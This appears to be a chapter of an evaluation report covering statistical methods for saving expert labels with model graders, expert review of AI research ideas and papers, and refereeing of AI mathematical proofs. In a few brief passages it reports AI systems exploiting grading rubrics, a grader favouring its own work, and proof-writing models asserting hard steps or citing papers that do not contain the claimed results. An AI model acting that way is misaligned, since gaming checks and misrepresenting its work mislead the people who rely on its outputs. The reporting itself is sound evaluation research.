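*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the method on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Each dataset has 1,098 to 1,955 source texts, with translations by 11 to 17 systems. People had scored every translation, so Gao and colleagues could hide most of the scores and compare their estimates with the full results. As graders, they used 25 to 35 automatic metrics per dataset, ranging from BLEU, an old metric that counts overlaps with a human translation, to neural networks trained to predict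 human scores.

The goal was to compare systems, and for that the rule needs a different correlation. For each source text, *Y* becomes the difference between the human scores of two systems' translations, and *F* becomes the difference between their metric scores. Averaging the squared correlation over all pairs of systems gives these savings:

| Dataset | Best metric | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 15.5% | 1.3% |
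| English to Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

These figures come from the formula and assume plenty of unlabeled translations. Gao and colleagues also drew repeated samples from the data and measured how many labels each metric saved. The measured savings correlated with the formula's at 0.86 to 0.99.

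Even the best savings are modest, partly because differences between systems are harder to predict than a single system's scores. Across the six datasets, the metrics' average correlation with human scores was between 0.27 and 0.43 for a single system, and between 0.17 and 0.25 for differences between systems. This is probably because some texts are hard for every system. A metric can correctly give low scores to all translations of a hard text without helping to decide which translation is better.

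Even so, using different texts for each system increased the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

A metric can also rank systems very well but save few labels. Gao and colleagues found that two metrics for Japanese-to-English translation each had a correlation of 0.987 with human graders on the systems' average scores, yet one would save 10.1% of the labels and the other only 5.6%. We therefore can't tell from DeepSeek's agreement with EuroExec's experts on the order of the six models how many expert hours it could have saved.

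There is a strong case for keeping some human labels, even though the savings are modest. Gao and colleagues also tried GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model for a score, without human correction. Its 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

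These metrics are from 2024 or earlier, and today's model graders may do better. LexRubric's grader, for instance, agreed with legal experts at a kappa of 0.59. For yes-or-no verdicts, the correlation is at least as high as kappa, so that grader could in principle reduce the number of expert labels needed for single criteria by about 35%.

### Why a weaker grader saves at most half

A better grader would raise the correlation, but a new frontier model may be as good as any grader available. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of removing its bias can more than halve the number of expert labels needed.

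The theorem assumes that grades are pass or fail and that experts grade a random sample. The method must be unbiased and use only the grades, without modeling how they depend on the content of the questions. The theorem also assumes that the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. This last assumption is meant for tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

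An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the grader agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100. In the best case, the grader fails all ten wrong answers and also fails ten right ones, so half of the answers it fails are right. The squared correlation between its grades and the experts' is then 0.44. If the model and the grader both improve to 99%, the squared correlation rises to 0.495, but it never exceeds 0.5 as they improve further together.

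Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no method under these assumptions can beat prediction-powered inference with the best λ. The squared correlation therefore determines the largest saving any such method can achieve.

They then show that the squared correlation is at most one half. For pass-or-fail grades, they do this by checking every point where it could reach its maximum. The argument is shorter for a grader that gives probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are accurate, so that answers with a grade of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. For those answers, the average squared error is

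0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

The average probability that the grader gives to the wrong verdict is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The second number is twice the first, and the same is true for any other probability. If *e* is the grader's average error in this second sense, its squared error is *e* ÷ 2. If the model gets a share *b* of its answers right, the variance of the expert grades is *b*(1 − *b*). The share of that variance that the grader fails to predict is then

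(*e* ÷ 2) ÷ (*b*(1 − *b*))

A grader no better than the model has an error *e* of at least 1 − *b*. Substituting 1 − *b* for *e* gives 1 ÷ 2*b*, which is at least one half because *b* can't be more than 1. The grader therefore predicts at most half of the variance and reduces the number of labels needed by at most half.

The limit can be much lower. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, the model gets everything right that the grader would, plus some more. Whenever the model is wrong, the grader makes the same mistake and marks the answer correct. Such a grader saves at most one ninth of the expert labels, or 11%. Using it without any expert labels would rank the best model last, because each improvement over the grader would count as a mistake.

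High agreement with experts doesn't remove the limit, or even guarantee that fewer expert grades are needed. If a model is right 95% of the time, a grader that passes 95% of its answers at random agrees with the experts on 90.5% of them. That grader is also unbiased on average, but because its grades have zero correlation with the experts' grades, using it doesn't reduce the number of expert grades needed.

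### The savings with real graders

Dorner and colleagues calculated the most labels that model graders from 2024 could save on three benchmarks. For MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the grader answered each question itself, and its answers replaced the answer key. Leading models such as GPT-4 could save more than half of the labels only when they graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. In other cases, they could often save much less than half.

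On MT-Bench, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4 saved almost half the labels for some models but never a full half. On TruthfulQA, a question-answering test, even the strongest model in the comparison saved less than half when it graded the weakest. In earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the method rarely made a set of labels worth more than a set 1.5 times as large, a saving of one third.

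Graders that gave probabilities did better than those that had to choose one answer. Llama 3.1 405B saved slightly more than half of the labels when it graded a model about 5% less accurate than itself, but less than half when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the grader compares with the model it grades, so newer graders will face the same limit when they grade newer models.

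### Graders that escape the limit

A grader that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more than half of the expert grading. The most it can save is 75% if it makes half as many mistakes as the model, and 95% if it makes a tenth as many. The actual savings may be much lower.

One way to get such a grader is to give it information that the model being evaluated didn't have. A fairly weak model can check an answer against an expert's reference solution or a detailed rubric, or run the evaluated model's code and look at the output. Developers can also train a specialized grader if they have enough expert labels from earlier work. Dorner and colleagues add that cheap, weaker models need evaluation too, and that using a frontier model to grade them can save more expert grades.

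The limit also does not apply to hard tests. The theorem depends on how the grader's agreement rate compares with the model's score, and frontier models score well below 80% on many expert benchmarks. In EuroExec, the best model solved 57% of the questions. If a grader agreed with the experts on 80% of verdicts for that model, the more general version of the theorem would allow savings of up to 59%. The factor-of-two limit therefore matters most on tests where models already succeed nearly every time.

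### Reusing known error rates

Another way to correct a grader is to work backward from its error rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For grading, it becomes

true pass rate = (grader's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. In the example with 100 labeled answers, they are 48/50, or 96%, and 30/50, or 60%. The grader passed 64% of the unlabeled answers, so the formula gives

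(0.64 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 43%

This is a poor use of the 100 labels. The standard error is about 6.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone, because the formula in effect sets λ to 1.8, almost three times the best value.

The formula is more attractive when evaluators already know the error rates from a large earlier study, because they need no new expert labels. But the rates have to be the same for the new model. If the new model's wrong answers are more convincing, the grader might catch only 50% of them instead of 60%. With a true pass rate of 45%, the grader would then pass about 71% of the answers, and the formula would give 55%. Such a change is quite likely, judging by GDPval's model grader and the models that learned to exploit rubrics. If experts have to label fresh answers anyway, prediction-powered inference makes better use of those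 labels.

### Choosing which answers experts see

In stratified sampling, evaluators divide the answers into groups, such as subjects or levels of difficulty, and choose some from each group for experts to grade. They then weight each group's result by the group's known size, so a chance excess of easy answers doesn't skew the overall result as it could in a purely random sample.

Evaluators can also collect more expert labels for groups of answers where the grader is less reliable. Suppose the grader is confident about 80% of answers and disagrees with experts on 5% of them, while it is unsure about the other 20% and disagrees with experts on 40% of those. If its mistakes are equally common in both directions, the best plan puts about 41% of the labels in the unsure group. For the same precision, this takes 22% fewer labels than dividing them in proportion to the groups' sizes.

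Stratifying by subject might also exceed the factor-of-two limit, because a grader that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues checked this across MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, it saved more in most subjects than overall, but never more than half. When those models graded GPT-4, one saved more than half in six subjects and the other in only one.

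Active sampling extends this idea by giving each answer its own chance of going to an expert, which is higher when the grader is unsure. To keep the estimate unbiased, evaluators divide each correction, *Y* − *F*, by that chance. If an expert grades an answer that had a 10% chance, its correction counts ten times, because the answer also represents about nine similar ones that no expert saw.

Every answer should have some chance of being sent to an expert, even when the automated grader is very confident, because a model that has learned to fool the grader will produce answers that the grader confidently gets wrong. Very small chances are also a problem. An answer with a 1% chance of selection counts a hundred times if it is picked, so a single surprising label can swing the whole result.

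### Rankings that choose the next comparison

Leaderboards often use the results so far to choose which models to compare next. Arena, a public site where users pick the better of two models' answers, can pair closely ranked models more often. Even so, on Arena's math leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends prediction-powered inference to sites that choose which pair of models people compare next. Its method, PP-Rank, adds a model grader's predictions to the human votes and divides each correction by the probability that the site would choose that pair. The same approach would work for expert grading if evaluators choose which outputs the experts compare next.

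The test used answers from ten models, with 10,000 simulated votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the model graders judged. Its aim was to identify the best model with enough confidence to certify the result. Choosing pairs at random achieved this in 38% of trials. Concentrating on models that might still be the best raised the rate to 52%, and adding the model grades raised it to 74%. In a separate test of how well PP-Rank estimated the models' scores, the average squared error fell by 36%, roughly what a correlation of 0.6 would give.

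These numbers may not carry over to real experts, because another AI model supplied the "human" votes, and people may be harder for a model grader to predict.

The test also shows that confidence intervals can miss the true difference between models if evaluators ignore how they chose the pairs. Sargent and colleagues calculated 90% intervals for the differences between all 45 pairs of models. When most votes went to the top five models, intervals from the standard version of prediction-powered inference almost never captured the true difference for the worst-affected pair. PP-Rank's intervals captured it in at least 88% of trials for every pair. The standard version fails because it gives each model a single strength score. These scores can't match every pair's win rate exactly, and the pairs with the most votes influence them most.

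Better model graders reduce the need for human votes but don't eliminate it. Sargent and colleagues proved this for the case where the prompt gives no clue about which answer a person will prefer. If the chance of asking people about a pair falls toward zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep improving at the normal pace as total votes accumulate. Only a perfect grader would make the votes unnecessary, and that is impossible because people's choices are partly random.

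### When there are too few labels

The usual confidence intervals and significance tests can fail with only a few dozen labels, which is when evaluators most want help from a model grader. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, using 20 labeled outputs and 800 unlabeled ones. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find one particular system better in 5% of such comparisons. The standard prediction-powered test did so in up to 12.3% of them, while the ordinary test on human scores alone never exceeded 5.9%.

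The main cause is that evaluators have to estimate λ and the variances from the same 20 labels. When Gao and colleagues used the true values instead, the error rate stayed close to 5%. The error rate was also higher with a better grader, rising from 7 to 9% at a correlation of 0.3 to 10 to 12% at a correlation of 0.7. With a good grader, more of the apparent precision depends on the estimated correlation, which may be too high by chance.

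They recommend a permutation test for small samples. If two systems are equally good, each difference between their scores is as likely to favor one as the other. The test therefore flips the sign of a random selection of the differences, recalculates the whole estimate, including λ, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the altered data rarely produce a gap as large as the original one, luck is an unlikely explanation. In the simulations, the test's error rate stayed at about 5%. However, it requires the differences to be spread symmetrically around their average, and it misses more real differences between systems than the standard test.

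A permutation test can't help if the grader's mistakes don't appear in the sample. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 5% of all answers and makes no other mistakes. A random sample of 20 labeled answers has a 36% chance of including none of these mistakes. The grader would then look perfect, and the evaluators would report a score five points too high with a very narrow confidence interval. With 100 labels, the chance of missing every mistake falls to 0.6%.

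## How do experts review AI-generated research ideas and papers?

Every method for getting more use out of a limited number of expert grades assumes that the experts' verdicts are the right standard. That assumption is especially doubtful for research. An expert who reads a proposed experiment has to guess how it will turn out, and it can take years to learn whether even a finished paper mattered.

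### Judging ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from people and from an AI system in a large blind study. The ideas were in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, and each proposed a new way of prompting a model. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the reasons the ideas were hard to grade still apply.

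Forty-nine NLP researchers each wrote one idea within ten days. They spent 5.5 hours on average and earned $300, with $1,000 bonuses for the best five. For each of seven topics, the AI system wrote 4,000 ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them. The study used 49 of the system's top-ranked ideas, plus 49 that the lead author picked by hand from all its ideas. A model rewrote all the human and AI ideas in the same style, and experts in a small test could not tell which ones came from AI.

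Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 reviews. They were paid $25 per review, and each review took 32 minutes on average. The reviewers gave the AI's top-ranked ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were almost the same, at 4.85 and 4.68. The AI ideas that the lead author picked by hand scored higher than both groups, so the lead author was evidently a better judge than the AI ranker.

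The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked them around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also paid little attention to whether an idea was practical. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with their excitement scores but only 0.10 with their feasibility scores.

Reviewers often disagreed about the same idea. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half put them on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test gives 66% for 2021 reviews at NeurIPS and 71.9% for a set of 2024 reviews at ICLR, both large AI conferences. Conference reviewers see experimental results, which probably explains much of the difference.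 With agreement as low as 56%, an average over many ideas can still show that one group is better, but the verdict on a single idea is very weak evidence of its quality.

### Carrying the ideas out

The obvious way to find out whether an idea is good is to try it. In the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, gave 43 researchers one idea each, chosen at random within the topics they preferred. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea, and nobody told them which. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the proposed method. (One AI idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist.)

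The work took an average of 103 hours per idea. Researchers earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, or about $2,660 each. The total for all 43 ideas was roughly 4,400 hours and $114,000, not counting computing costs. Another 23 people signed up but didn't finish, almost all for personal reasons.

Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects, at $50 each. The reviews took 52 minutes on average, or about 160 hours in total, almost the same as in the first study. The table compares the average scores, out of 10, for the same ideas before and after someone carried them out.

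| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures, which erased the AI ideas' lead. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

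The reviewers' comments help explain why. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed the method would work and scored the idea on that basis. Afterward they could see whether it had worked, and they also noticed problems that almost nobody had raised when reading the proposal, such as missing comparisons with older methods and high computing requirements.

Six of the AI ideas proposed human evaluation, and the researchers switched all six to automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of these ideas had won praise for its plan to recruit native speakers of several languages. After the switch to a model grader, a reviewer complained that without human evaluation it was hard to tell whether the method worked. When Si and colleagues left these six ideas out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

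The early scores were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's early and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few ideas, the margins of error on these figures are more than 0.4 either way, and noise in the scores pushes any correlation toward zero. There may well be a modest real relationship, but using the early scores to choose among these ideas would have helped little.

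Judging an idea took about half an hour, while testing it took about a hundred hours, spread over as much as three months. Hiring more reviewers would make the initial judgment more precise, but they would all still lack the information that comes from testing the idea. Today's agents could probably carry out many of these projects much faster, since the experiments need only code and access to a model. Agents can't speed up a clinical trial in the same way, and untested ideas will pile up in fields where testing stays slow.

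### Can a model judge ideas as well as an expert?

In 2024, the best model grader that Si and colleagues tried matched the reviewers' ranking only 53.3% of the time. Newer models do much better. For *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a database of findings and open problems from 256,227 AI papers, then had models use it to propose research. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 graded the proposals.

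To check this grading, three human experts scored 72 of the ideas without knowing which system had produced them. They rated each idea on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness (whether the argument behind the idea holds up). Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's. The weakest model grader, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Soundness was the hardest quality for both experts and models to agree on.

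On this evidence, the best model grader is about as good as one more expert, or perhaps slightly worse. If the 0.59 is a correlation with the three experts' average, the right comparison is a fourth expert's correlation with that average. That would be about 0.67, because the average of three experts' grades is less noisy than one expert's grades.

GPT-6 Astra had also written all 72 ideas. A general preference for its own work would raise every score by a similar amount, so it wouldn't show up in the correlation. The scores can be too high even when the ranking is good. GPT-6 Astra gave the main system's ideas an average of 4.18 out of 5 for importance, while Opus 5.5 gave the same ideas 3.26.

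The soundness score seems to measure how fully an idea is explained rather than the idea itself. When Liu and colleagues had a model expand the short proposals into detailed plans with the same core idea, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08, while importance fell slightly. A longer explanation makes an argument look more complete and may really improve the proposal, but it doesn't make the idea any more likely to work.

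The bigger problem is that nobody carried out these ideas. A grader that agrees with experts about untested ideas will share their mistakes about which ideas will succeed, and those mistakes were large in the execution study.

One way to avoid the wait is to use research that people have already done. For each of 69 papers, Liu and colleagues gave several systems only literature that predated the paper and checked whether any of up to ten proposals matched it. When GPT-6 Astra graded the best system's proposals, it found one with the same or a closely related mechanism for 21% of the papers. Opus 5.5 found one for 11%, so even this test depends heavily on the grader. The models may also have memorized some of the papers in training. Like the research-plan rubrics that Goel and colleagues took from published papers, the test gives no credit for a good idea that nobody has published.

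### When two committees review the same paper

Reviewers of a finished paper at least have results to look at. In a conference's peer review, a few researchers in the field read and score each submission, and more senior ones decide which to accept. NeurIPS tested how reliable this process is in 2014 and 2021 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021.

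How bad this is depends on how many papers get in. NeurIPS accepted roughly a quarter of submissions in those years. For 1,000 papers, the result would look like this:

| | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 125 | 125 |
| Committee A rejects | 125 | 625 |

If the committees had chosen papers at random, each would have rejected 75% of the papers that the other accepted. The actual figure was 50%, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.33). Most of the decisions they agreed on were rejections.

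A single acceptance is weak evidence that an AI system produces good research, particularly if its developer can submit several papers. If each of three papers independently has a 30% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 66%.

### AI-written papers under review

In the best-known case, the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three AI-generated papers to an ICLR workshop in 2025. Its AI Scientist system generated the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. The workshop organizers had agreed to the submissions and told reviewers that some papers might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

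One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6, which was enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The other two didn't get in. Workshops are much less selective than the main conference, and Sakana judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. It also found embarrassing mistakes, such as crediting a well-known 1997 neural network design to a 2016 textbook. In 2026, a paper describing the system appeared in Nature, which has a much harder review to pass. But people wrote that paper, and the reviewers assessed the system as a whole rather than one of its papers.

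Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. AI systems reviewed the submissions, and people reviewed the leading candidates. The conference accepted 48 papers.

Scores from AI reviewers need careful interpretation. *Can AI replace human paper reviewers*, a blog post that analyzes 751 AI reviews, found that all of them gave the maximum confidence score of 5 out of 5, even when two AI reviewers reached opposite conclusions about the same paper. On papers that people had also reviewed, the AI scores were about one point higher on average than the human scores.

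Reviewers now receive AI-written papers outside of announced experiments. NeurIPS ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new experiments. The detector found AI-generated text throughout 273 of them, or 28.2%. Audits put its false alarm rate below 0.1%, so fewer than one of the 273 should be a false alarm, though AI may not have written every word of these papers or come up with their ideas. The detector flagged only 1% of papers accepted to ICLR in 2026, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the ICLR figure excludes rejected submissions.

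### AI reviewers at conference scale

Submissions are growing faster than most conferences can comfortably handle. Submissions to the main NeurIPS program rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). AAAI, another large AI conference, received over 30,000 submissions for 2026, twice as many as the year before. It needed more than 28,000 reviewers and senior committee members, nearly three times the previous year's number.

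AAAI also tried AI reviewers on a large scale. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI system produced all of its reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. At 52 minutes each, two human reviews of every paper would take about 40,000 hours. That is probably an underestimate, because the 52-minute figure comes from reviews of four-page papers.

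Authors and committee members completed 5,834 surveys rating individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with their largest lead, 0.67 points, in spotting technical errors. They did worse on the other three: overemphasizing minor issues, containing technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions.

These results are encouraging, but people chose whether to respond. Authors also favored the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, and may have found them easier to like because they contained no scores or recommendations, whereas human reviews could get their paper rejected. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

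Kim and colleagues made a more careful comparison by asking scientists to grade the reviews. They took the published human reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the reviews, at about seven minutes per rating. They judged, in order, whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

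| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat even the best human reviewer in the last column, although it was wrong more often. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper and say this held them to a stricter standard. The limit may have helped them, because a reviewer allowed only five points will leave out the trivial ones, while a human who also lists typos gets a lower percentage. The best human reviewers received 544 ratings that passed all three tests, and GPT-5.2 received 259. An author would probably learn more from the human review, but would have to read much more that doesn't matter.

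The AI reviewers also tended to make the same criticisms as each other. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of the pairs the study compared, whereas two human reviewers did so in about 3%. GPT-5.4 judged which criticisms matched, and Kim and colleagues corrected its counts with Rogan and Gladen's formula. The 3% figure is uncertain because GPT-5.4 wrongly matched about 3% of unrelated pairs, so around half of the human matches it found would be false. Still, the difference between humans and AI is large enough that it is probably real. Three AI reviewers together found fewer than half of the human reviewers' criticisms, so replacing a whole panel with AI would lose many criticisms, though replacing one reviewer would lose far fewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human had raised, and 82% of those were correct.

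Other conferences are using AI in more limited ways. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors AI feedback that reviewers never saw. About 4,500 papers received it, usually within about half an hour. For 2026, NeurIPS designed a randomized experiment in which a reviewer handles some papers without AI, some with a chatbot and little guidance, and some with a chatbot and structured guidance. This should show whether AI help changes human reviews.

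Reviewers may secretly use AI even for papers they are supposed to review without it. NeurIPS forbids them to share submissions with any AI model it hasn't approved, but such rules are evidently hard to enforce. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram's makers that AI generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR. If the same happened in the NeurIPS experiment, the groups would look more alike than they should.

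### Correctness, novelty and importance

A reviewer's score combines several judgments, and experts aren't equally good at all of them. The most straightforward is whether the work is correct, which a reader can often settle from the paper itself by checking a calculation or running the code. AI reviewers are already useful for this. Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into published papers, and their system's reviews mentioned 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those that affected a paper's significance. The system had detected some of the remaining errors at an earlier stage but left them out of the final review.

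Experts disagree about whether a criticism is correct more than the raw agreement rate suggests. In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time. But they judged most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.28. If both scientists rejected criticisms at about the same rate, when one called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time.

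A reviewer can show that an idea isn't new by finding an earlier paper, as 80 of the 298 reviews in the first idea study tried to do, but failing to find one proves little. Novelty scores also seem to reflect more than whether similar work exists. In the execution study, the AI ideas scored a full point lower on novelty after they were carried out, even though the proposed methods hadn't changed. Perhaps an idea seems less original once it has failed, or perhaps reviewers understood the methods better when they could see the code and results.

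AI reviewers have had particular trouble judging novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with experts, they focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. At AAAI, the most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI misjudged novelty, significance and impact. This could plausibly improve quickly, since a model can search far more literature than a person can.

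Experts are least able to check judgments of importance. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study agreed only 59.9% of the time on whether a criticism was significant, marginal or not worth making. Raw agreement is expected to be lower with three options than with two, and kappa was 0.31, about the same as for correctness. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1 because most of the criticisms were correct, and by that measure agreement was much lower for significance (0.44) than for correctness (0.82).

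Reviewers can agree with one another and still misjudge a paper's importance. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, later checked the accepted papers' citation counts and found that they did not correlate with the reviewers' quality scores. Citations are an imperfect measure of importance, and these had taken about seven years to accumulate.

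## Who checks the proofs when AI does mathematics?

Mathematical proofs should be easier to judge than research ideas, because a proof is either correct or not, and a specialist with enough time can usually tell by reading it. But only a handful of people may know the area well enough, and AI systems now write proofs much faster than those people can read them.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

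First Proof is a nonprofit project in which research mathematicians test AI systems on problems that people have solved but not yet published. In the first round, in February 2026, the organizers posted ten problems, let anyone try them for a week, and left the grading to informal discussion. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an internal model's attempts, OpenAI also acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

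The second round therefore had formal refereeing. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, give this calendar:

| Dates in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to May | Mathematicians contributed problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and another expert refereed each proof |
| May 28 to June 1 | Four AI systems tried all ten problems, with a limit of 24 hours per system |
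| June 4 to 8 | Thirty referees graded the solutions, and the editors decided on the verdicts |
| June 10 | First Proof published the results |

One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs built by academic teams that call public models many times and check the models' work. The systems produced 39 solutions rather than 40 because errors in OpenAI's service prevented one harness from answering one problem.

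Finding three referees for each problem took several rounds of invitations. At least two of them reported on each solution, which was labeled with a random animal name instead of the system's name. Most of the refereeing took place at a two-day meeting at Harvard. If all 30 people worked two eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours, or about 12 hours per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took about 40 minutes and cost about $12 per problem.

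The referees used four grades, much like a journal's. The last column counts the editors' final verdicts.

| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy isn't clearly salvageable | 19 |

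The first two grades counted as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. When referees asked where it was, the editors told them a revision was minor if they wouldn't need to see the correction after a mathematician in the field had made it. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a solution that passes needs no more of the referee's time.

A correct, comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions for bad writing or missing citations. On one problem, three systems closely followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and two of them did not cite the paper. All three solutions passed, although the referees thought that one of them would probably have been rejected immediately if a human author had submitted it.

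Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best system, a harness called ProofCouncil, earned passing grades on six and might well have earned a seventh without the errors in OpenAI's service. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro earned five. The referees seem to have agreed far more than reviewers of research ideas do, and most of the disagreements the editors describe were between neighboring grades. However, the referees could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts weren't fully independent.

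### The hard step, asserted

Many of the AI solutions gave meticulous detail on the routine steps but too little on the hardest one, sometimes offering only an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the claimed result.

For a problem set by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a Guth paper that contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but other cases were harder to check. In a problem about random processes, the same model cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere". The difficulty of the problem lay in that gap, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error. ProofCouncil relied on a supposedly known fact that isn't in the literature. The referees think it is probably true, and they spent a lot of time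 considering how one might prove it.

Spot checks often miss this fault. If one step in 50 is wrong, a referee who checks ten at random will miss it 80% of the time. The referee has to work out where the problem is hard and then check whether the solution deals with that difficulty, which takes a specialist. Even correct proofs could be slow to read. One referee called a solution essentially flawless but found it hard to check line by line, because the technical arguments were tangled together and unmotivated.

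### The third batch

First Proof repeated the exercise in the fall with ten new problems and five systems. Testing ran from October 2 to 5, thirty reviewers met on October 8 and 9, and the results came out on October 14 (First Proof, 2026). ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Astra's attempts cost $36 in total, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June.

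The human work didn't speed up in the same way. Each batch took about thirty referees, and publication came nine days after testing ended. Nine days is very fast by the standards of mathematics journals, and it was possible only because the organizers had arranged the meetings in advance.

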